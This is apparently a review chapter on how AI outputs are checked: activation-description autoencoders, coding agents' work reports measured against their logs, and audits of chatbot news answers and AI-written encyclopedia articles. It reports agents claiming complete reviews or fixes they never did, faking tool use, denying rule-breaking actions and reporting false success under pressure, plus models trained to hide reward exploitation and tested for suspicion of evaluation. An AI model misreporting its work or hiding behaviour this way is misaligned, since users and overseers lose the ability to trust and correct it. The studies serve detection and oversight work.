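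The rebuilding score can undervalue a correct description because the reconstructor must give a single answer. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly rules out east and west leaves north and south, but their average is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess doesn't change and the score doesn't improve. Lek's team designed an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor uses the description to recover an activation from a noisy copy, so ruling out possibilities does improve the score. Most claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions were still unsupported or contradicted, but the share was 61–73%, compared with 78–84% for the team's standard NLAs, and the descriptions were about as informative.

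### Why rebuilding is a weak check on single claims

If a false claim doesn't reflect the activation, deleting it should harm the reconstruction less than deleting a true one. Fraser-Taliente's team found this on average, but individual results varied so much that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Deleting a false claim also did more harm if the claim was related to the text. Šekrst and Geld therefore argue that claims score higher when they are closer to the subject, and that true claims score higher because they are usually the closest.

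Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes between matching a description to its activation and telling a true description of that activation from a false one. Both were tested by scoring descriptions with the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance in a sample of 35.

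However, the second test assumes that the original description is true. Lek's team found that 93% of the claims from Qwen2.5-7B's released NLA were unsupported or contradicted. Many of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no right answer for the reconstructor to find.

An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite tests more directly whether good rebuilding requires true descriptions. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote sensible starting descriptions, as usual. For the other, it wrote descriptions that were related to the text but deliberately false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

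| Starting descriptions | Fraction of variance explained | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. That is not much higher than the ordinary NLA's 92.4%, which had risen from 79% during training. The false descriptions also contained some truth, because Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. The reconstructor may need little else, since an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each sensible description, which covers the end of the text, reached 0.67.

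The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents, and a language model judged the claims. The exact percentages may not apply to larger NLAs, but the experiment shows that an NLA can get a high rebuilding score even when almost none of its claims are true.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B depends on each specific claim. A model replaced one claim in a description with a false alternative, and the reconstructor read both versions:

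```
dependence = rebuilding score with the original claim
           − rebuilding score with the changed claim
```

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Of the 1,517 claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. Precise edits mattered because another editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the reconstructor seem about seven times as dependent on the claims.

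Dingeto calls the 2% figure a lower bound because rebuilding is not very sensitive to what an activation contains. In a related check, it detected a topic in only 28% of the cases where the topic was known to be present. If the main test missed dependence equally often, the actual share would be nearer 8%, which is still small. Neither figure measures how many claims are true, since the reconstruction can depend on a false claim or be unaffected by a true one.

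Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while hiding its content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on the general meaning. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* seems to contradict this. In 400 descriptions, replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered the explained fraction of variance by 0.219, while replacing topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Both results can be right, because details that matter little one at a time may matter a lot together. A wrong name can also help the reconstructor if the verbalizer tends to use it for a particular kind of text.

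### Stories with known contents

It is hard to know exactly what an activation contains when a model reads ordinary text. Dingeto therefore generated 120,000 short stories by filling five blanks in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He trained a small network on them and recorded its activation between the object and the activity. The activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending because the network hadn't read them yet.

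In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description had a rebuilding score of 0.94, even though most of it was wrong:

| Claim in the description | Correct answer | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
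| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. It and the verbalizer had developed a private code, in which a word like "market" helped to rebuild the activation without meaning that the story involved a market. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's descriptions, it still relied on true claims but much less on the coded words.

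Full-size NLAs may not develop such codes. Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the activations produced from the altered text were only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence against a code based on exact wording. But Dingeto's kind of code might survive these changes, since a paraphrase or a French translation would still put Mia at a market. Dingeto attributes the released Qwen NLA's failure mainly to specific facts that were missing from the activation.

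### Changing the internal state

The Dallas experiment described earlier tested an explanation by changing the network's internal state and watching its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to work out how to alter the activation:

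```
new activation = original activation
  + strength × (rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text)
```

With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The change might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, without changing a plan.

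A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random alteration had less effect.

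Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the answer, but they question whether the state was a belief about rewards. It could have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency to choose even numbers, and either might respond to the same change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the state affects the choice of number than that the model believes even numbers are rewarded.

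### Networks with planted secrets

Researchers can also plant something in a network and see whether the descriptions reveal it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They had NLAs describe how each altered model's activations differed from the original's, and this recovered the word for most of the models.

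Fraser-Taliente's team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a more complicated hidden behavior. It had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model identified the cause of its behavior more often when they had an NLA, and could do so without seeing any of its training data.

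This is good evidence that NLAs can help an investigation, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the secret from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so the planted knowledge was already in its weights. The results also depended on the layer, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not the flaws in the scoring system that explained them.

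### Checking descriptions with probes

A *probe* is a simple program trained on examples with known answers to read one kind of fact from activations. It can check a description independently of the reconstructor. In the story experiment, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a confident probe disagreed with it. The NLA made 733 false claims about the parts of the stories that the network had already read. The probes flagged 27 claims, all of them false, so precision was 100% but the detection rate was under 4%. The network's activations no longer held most of these facts clearly enough for a probe to read them.

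Dingeto's solution is to train the network itself to keep chosen facts readable. A new NLA for such a network made no false claims about the parts of the stories the network had already read. When the same approach was used on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, probes detected 93% of false claims about chosen words with a precision of 87%.

The improvement didn't extend to words outside the chosen list, and the method can't check a finished model without further training. A probe also shows only that a fact is stored, not that the network uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations containing the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

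### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend NLAs as a way to form hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any plausible reason to expect it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Because these examples were independent evidence of the fault, the descriptions only had to suggest where to look.

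Šekrst and Geld reply that this works only when another test is available. There may be no other test for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente's team tried to address this problem by changing conditions that should affect suspicion. Descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In seven of the 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never wrote about being tested. They did so in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations.

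These results show that the descriptions change depending on something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts or a familiar benchmark format, even if the network has no belief about being tested.

It is risky to conclude that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested because descriptions of its internal states don't mention testing. In an evaluation that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response, which explains part of the gap. But even where the model wrote openly that it might be in a test, the descriptions of neighbouring words didn't mention it.

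## Agents' reports of their own work compared with the record

When an AI agent finishes a task, such as editing code or reviewing files, it usually writes a *work report* describing what it did and achieved. This report may be all the user reads before accepting the work, and all another agent has to go on if it continues the job later. But an agent's actions, unlike a network's internal states, leave a readable record, so people can check many of the report's claims exactly.

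*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The added code relied on a routine that threw away every database command because each one began with a comment, so the tables the agent had reported were never created.

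### What a record can settle

Suppose an agent has to repair the clean-up program so that it stops with an error when its folder is missing. It reports:

> I read every file in the project and fixed the missing-folder problem. All tests pass, and the program is ready to use.

| Claim | Automatic check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It read every file | Look for each file's text in what the agent's tools returned | Whether the agent noticed what mattered |
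| It fixed the missing-folder problem | Run the program on a missing folder | Whether the repair broke something else |
| All tests pass | Find the test results, and confirm that the code hasn't changed since | Whether the tests cover the right behaviour |
| The program is ready to use | None | Whether it does what the company needs |

Changes made after a program's last run are easy to overlook. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on two trial cases, but the finished file differed from every version the agent had run.

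Checking whether the work meets the request usually takes judgement. In one of Yang's cases, a user wanted a web page to offer a list of domains instead of a text box. The agent changed one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that it had made all the changes. Other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Someone could confirm the edit and the successful build from a log, but spotting the error in the report required knowing that the request covered the whole page.

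The record is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use.

### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth's team built OverclaimBench (September 2026) to measure *overclaims*, statements in a work report that the agent's own record contradicts. It has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each involves between 100 and 519 files and ends with a one-page brief. The instructions include a request to explain how the agent scoped its review, but no pressure to report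 success. Each of the eight commercial models can take in all the files for any one task at once.

Those eight models and four open-weight ones each attempted every task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The generous rule described earlier counts a file as touched if the agent or one of its helper agents received even one unique line from it. Even so, the agent left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

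Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the report from each incomplete run with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. The last column of the table gives the share of planted defects that the reports missed.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
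| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The last two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. A reviewer may reasonably leave files out to search for the riskiest code first, but the reader needs to know that they were left out. Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named a large group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

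How models compare depends on whether a report that doesn't mention unfinished work counts as misleading. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Opus 5. But Grok 4.6 didn't mention the unfinished work in another 66%, while Opus 5 disclosed it whenever it didn't make a false claim. Counting both false claims and omissions, the rate was 76% for Grok 4.6 and 59% for Opus 5.

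Over eight repeats, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the incomplete runs. Most changes in its verdicts were between silence and a false claim, so they barely affect the 80.4%. This shows that the judge was consistent, but doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

The tasks are a bigger limitation. Smyth's team developed them mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, and made them demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates come from long, tedious reviews and could be much lower for ordinary requests.

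### Missed defects and helper agents

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. They probably missed more because they hadn't read the evidence. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

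Almost a fifth of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the lines. Agents also overlooked defects in text they were given. When Smyth's team gave a model a single faulty proof, in some reports it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it. In those reports it also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

In another 1,200 runs with six models, the team required helper agents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers improve coverage but not honesty. A user would still receive fewer misleading reports with helpers, about 31% of all reviews instead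 of 46%. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have been the harder ones, so the 81% and 94% aren't strictly comparable.

### Reports from real programming sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs of 20,574 sessions of ordinary work and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. That share grew over time, although episodes of all kinds became less common. The figure leaves out any false report that the developer didn't notice.

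Yang and colleagues (November 2026) used the part of this material that comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers who chose to have their work with agents logged. They started with cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem, then compared each disputed claim with the record. They could classify 339 claims:

| Type of problem | Share of claims | Example |
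|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | It stated that a tool prints no closing message in trial mode, but the tool does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported a new version as healthy when the health check had tested the old one |

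The shares total more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem. Overstated success may be so common here partly because users notice when a reported fix doesn't work. Most of these reports also described some real work. The agent that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests before sending them to the wrong place.

Admitted cases can't show how common false reports are, so Yang's team also drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where possible. Of the 435 reports this produced, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One author labelled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before each report, and another verified the labels.

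A claim counted as faithful if the records fully supported it, including any conditions it mentioned and the version of the work it described. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes claims that are merely unsupported. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle were left unresolved. The other 62.76% of reports include those with only unresolved problems, so that group hasn't been shown to be accurate.

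The sample also leaves out private company projects and may be missing sessions that developers abandoned. Yang and colleagues therefore present the 37.24% figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang's team also built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra split a report into claims and compare each with the earlier record, looking for the kinds of problems found in the admitted cases. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

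| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% | 91% |
| Simple request | 60% | 4% | 79% |

These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector passed, only about 3% were.

The team that designed the detector also produced the reference labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors. The test also left out unresolved claims, which are probably among the hardest to judge. Some disagreements were about how strict a checker should be. When an agent reported that installing a package had created a file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The human labeler accepted it because that kind of installation normally creates the file.

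Older models did much worse at judging whether an agent had succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the agent's closing message with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In a false success, an agent might announce a refund that the database doesn't contain. Given one real success and one false one, the best of five judging models could tell them apart at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task requirements didn't raise this ceiling. They tended to believe confident closing language whether or not the agent had succeeded.

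False claims of success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but the tasks differed in other ways too. About 6% of all conversations, successful or not, ended in a false claim of success.

Agents can also deny work they have done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents that handled bank customers' requests and found that only 0.1% of 3,120 episodes contained an explicit claim of an action the agent hadn't taken. But in 26% of the 287 episodes where an agent broke the bank's rules, two judging models agreed that it had denied the action it took. Typically, the agent cancelled a credit agreement after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed and it couldn't make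 an exception, so someone who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal.

### Descriptions that don't match the code change

Agents that work on shared software projects usually submit a *pull request*, a proposed code change with a written description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 of these from five agents:

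```
score = 0.3 × how well the description's length fits the size of the change
      + 0.4 × how well the file types it mentions match those changed
      + 0.3 × how well its wording fits the kind of task
```

A description counted as clearly mismatched if it scored below 0.61. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a description that lists new tests when no test file has changed would score at most 0.60, and so count as mismatched. A description with a false statement that a bug is fixed could still get the maximum score, because the scoring doesn't check individual claims.

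By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were clearly mismatched. On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the measure had a precision of 74% and a detection rate of 55%. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 550, or 2.4%. But the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, so the sample probably includes too few of the high-scoring descriptions that make up most of the collection. If so, the measure could miss more mismatches than this estimate allows for.

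The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or clearly mismatched. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

Developers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests. Developers accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%. The correlation remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but unfinished work could still explain part of it. If an agent describes its plan and then stops before writing the code, the description won't match the code, and developers will reject the request anyway.

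Similarity scores are an even less direct check of facts, because a summary with one false sentence could still score highly. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' descriptions of single edits matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), while their summaries of whole pull requests matched the underlying edits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

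### Why the rates differ so much

The headline figures of 1.7%, 37.24% and 67.9% don't conflict, because each counts something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Descriptions that clearly mismatch the change as a whole | 23,247 pull requests in public projects |
| 37.24% | Reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports from logged sessions |
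| 67.9% | Reviews that left at least one file unread, whether or not the agent admitted it | 1,140 runs of five demanding tasks |

A pull request with nine true claims and one false one would count as unfaithful by Yang's method but would probably pass Gong's. The 67.9% includes agents that admitted the gap, so it isn't a rate of false reporting. The closest equivalents from OverclaimBench are the 54.6% of all runs that were misleading and the 35.9% that contained an explicit false claim. Most of the models behind the pull requests are also much older than those in OverclaimBench, since the pull requests come from a collection that Pham and Ghaleb say covers December 2024 to July 2025.

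### Checks made too early

An agent can check its work, get a good result and still write a false report. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in live software systems. In one extra experiment, an outside process that the agent couldn't reach put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

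In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had fixed a database fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write, which succeeded because it fell in the brief gap before the fault returned. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported that the fault remained. In the ordinary version of the task, the same agent made the repair in all 17 runs and reported it accurately. Fu's team designed the experiment to test their verifier, which rejected all 11 false reports. They don't present the experiment as a measure of how honest agents are, and it covers only one agent and one task.

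Agents often stopped too soon in the main benchmark as well. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, the agent applied only part of the known solution. It declared 549 of these repairs complete, but only 15 of the 595 attempts passed. The benchmark's verifier monitors the system for three minutes under continuing traffic and checks whether the repair still holds after a restart or when the fault's trigger returns. An agent could make similar checks before reporting, which would take a few minutes.

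### What false reports can show about intent

None of these rates measures lying. An agent lies only if it makes a claim it treats as false, and a log of its actions doesn't show how it treated the claim. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define an overclaim without reference to intent. The agents in their study had the information to report accurately, but they could have lost track of it or confused their plans with their actions.

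In *AgentSWE*, all nine final reports that the record contradicted were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. This suggests a bias towards reporting success, since random errors should sometimes understate the work. Smyth and colleagues propose that training may cause the bias, if graders reward reports that look successful without checking the work, but they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for an earlier model's false claims about its actions, and later rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

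The bank agents made the opposite error and denied things they had done. Agents may tend to describe what *should* have happened, such as a complete review or a refusal that followed the rules. This could explain both patterns, as well as the reports that silently corrected a faulty proof. No study here has tested this explanation directly.

Experiments that obstruct the agent give better evidence about whether misreporting is intentional. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents had to work with broken tools or missing files. When they couldn't open a file, they usually guessed or simulated an answer instead of reporting the problem. These agents could see the failure, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation than it was for the agents whose database test succeeded.

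*DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with instructions that pressured the agent to report success. Pressure led to more deceptive reports in all three kinds of task. In one case, the agent correctly noted during its work that it had not completed a required security check, but it still falsely reported success, as the instructions had urged. This is weaker evidence that the agent planned to deceive, because it may simply have been following instructions.

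## Audits of machine-written text already in use

An audit examines published text or text that people receive from a product, whereas a benchmark gives a model prepared tasks. Audits can therefore reveal faults in a product's search tools and default settings, as well as errors that survived human review. But the auditor still chooses what to examine and what counts as an error, and both choices can greatly affect the result.

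Auditors can also have trouble obtaining the text that ordinary users see. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots through developer access and said it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps. Google objected that the test used outdated Gemini models and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Google ran its own test only after Full Fact contacted it, so that test doesn't show what users saw earlier.

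### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The assistants answered in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

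A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect on the answer, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader.

| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| **At least one significant problem** | **45%** |

Some answers had several problems, and the total also includes answers that added a slant to a broadcaster's reporting. Including minor problems raises the total to 81%. Some errors were basic, such as a Copilot answer that named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

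The share of answers with a significant problem, 45%, is a poor guide to how often the facts were wrong, because a correct answer could still fail for giving no sources. Gemini produced more than half of the significant sourcing problems. In one answer, it attributed several points to CBC News and gave five links, none of them to CBC. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem would fall to about 34%. But excluding quotations, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracy, at 14%, compared with 16–20% for the others.

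The choice of questions matters at least as much. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An audit of only the six questions with the highest rates would have found about 44%, and an audit of only the six with the lowest about 15%. The broadcasters ignored difficulty when choosing questions, but they favoured topics that most of them had covered. They also had to choose early, which left less room for breaking news.

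The test conditions also differed somewhat from ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which the EBU thinks may explain Gemini's empty attributions. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The judges worked for organisations with an interest in the result, since the EBU wants regulators to act on how assistants use its members' news. Each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant problem had clear evidence behind it. This should have removed many false alarms, but it couldn't reveal problems the first journalist had missed.

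The BBC had run a similar audit on answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop probably too large to be due to chance. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance because the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers. For three of the assistants, the BBC tested paid versions in the first round and free versions in the second.

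### Different standards, different failure rates

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots chose the wrong answer 1,497 times out of 12,600, or 12%. When they had to answer in their own words, their accuracy was 16–17 percentage points lower.

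A study by Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports two very different figures for the answers about elections:

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Stanford | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
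| Forum AI, elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or source selection | 90% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | 36% |

Even with multiple-choice questions, the number of errors an audit finds depends on its answer key. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Suzgun and Zou counted this as an error because it contradicted the article, but the contradiction doesn't establish which figure is right. Substituting another source in this way was a common cause of errors, and it helps explain why accuracy was lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other five regions (89–91%). *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper on the same audit, adds that using BBC articles favours chatbots with freer access to the BBC's website.

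Users also ask questions that contain mistakes. When Suzgun and Zou added a small false detail to each question, accuracy for four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

Asking a question once can also miss intermittent errors. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right, but several changed their answers from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Daily repetition is a good way to find such changes, but the thousands of answers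 cover only 22 subjects.

### Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia and the web

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI produces with a language model. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) checked Grokipedia's versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. A small model chose up to ten claims from each article and compared them first with Wikipedia's article on the subject, then with pages from 133 approved websites. The researchers ran the same check on articles their own system had written from a model's memory alone.

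| Articles | Evidence | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Grokipedia | Web | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| Written from memory | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Written from memory | Web | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

"True" here means supported by the evidence. An unverifiable claim may be correct but drawn from another source, or it may be made up. If the other verdicts are right, between 1.8% and 20.9% of Grokipedia's claims are wrong, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are wrong. If half of them were, the error rate would be about 11%. Cao and colleagues found a share close to half for unsupported details in summaries.

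Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable claims in their own system's articles to gaps in the available evidence. The share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% to 43% as the subjects became more obscure, while the share of false claims stayed at 2% or below. But the system could also produce this pattern by inventing details, because few sources contradict a made-up detail about an obscure person.

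Using Wikipedia as the standard of truth can also misjudge claims. Grokipedia's text is often close to Wikipedia's, so an error copied from Wikipedia would count as true, and a correction of that error would count as false. The web comparison partly avoids this problem by excluding Wikipedia and its copies.

The table is only weak evidence that Grokipedia is less accurate than the articles written from memory. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words, compared with 2,016 for those written from memory, so they probably contain more details that Wikipedia lacks. Ten claims are also a small sample of such a long article.

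The shares of claims judged false are uncertain too. A person reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 claims as false, so at least nine of the 33 "false" verdicts were mistaken. The model may also have judged some false claims true. Since it judged most claims true, even a low rate of such mistakes could offset the mistaken "false" verdicts.

### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

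Some doctors use AI systems that record a consultation and write the clinical note. The recording gives an auditor a much fuller ground truth than an encyclopedia does, and makes it possible to measure what the note leaves out as well as what it invents:

```
invention rate = invented statements / all statements in the note
omission rate  = missing facts / all relevant facts in the recording
```

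Suppose a note contains 40 statements, one of which reports an allergy the patient never mentioned, and leaves out three of the 30 relevant facts in the recording. The invention rate is 2.5% and the omission rate is 10%. The system could reduce inventions by writing less, but it would then probably omit more, so an audit needs both figures.

The omission rate depends more on judgement, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. Neither rate measures harm, since leaving out a dangerous allergy counts the same as leaving out a mild headache. A note can also be correct without support from the recording, for example when it describes a rash that the doctor saw but didn't mention aloud.

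### Invented cases in court filings

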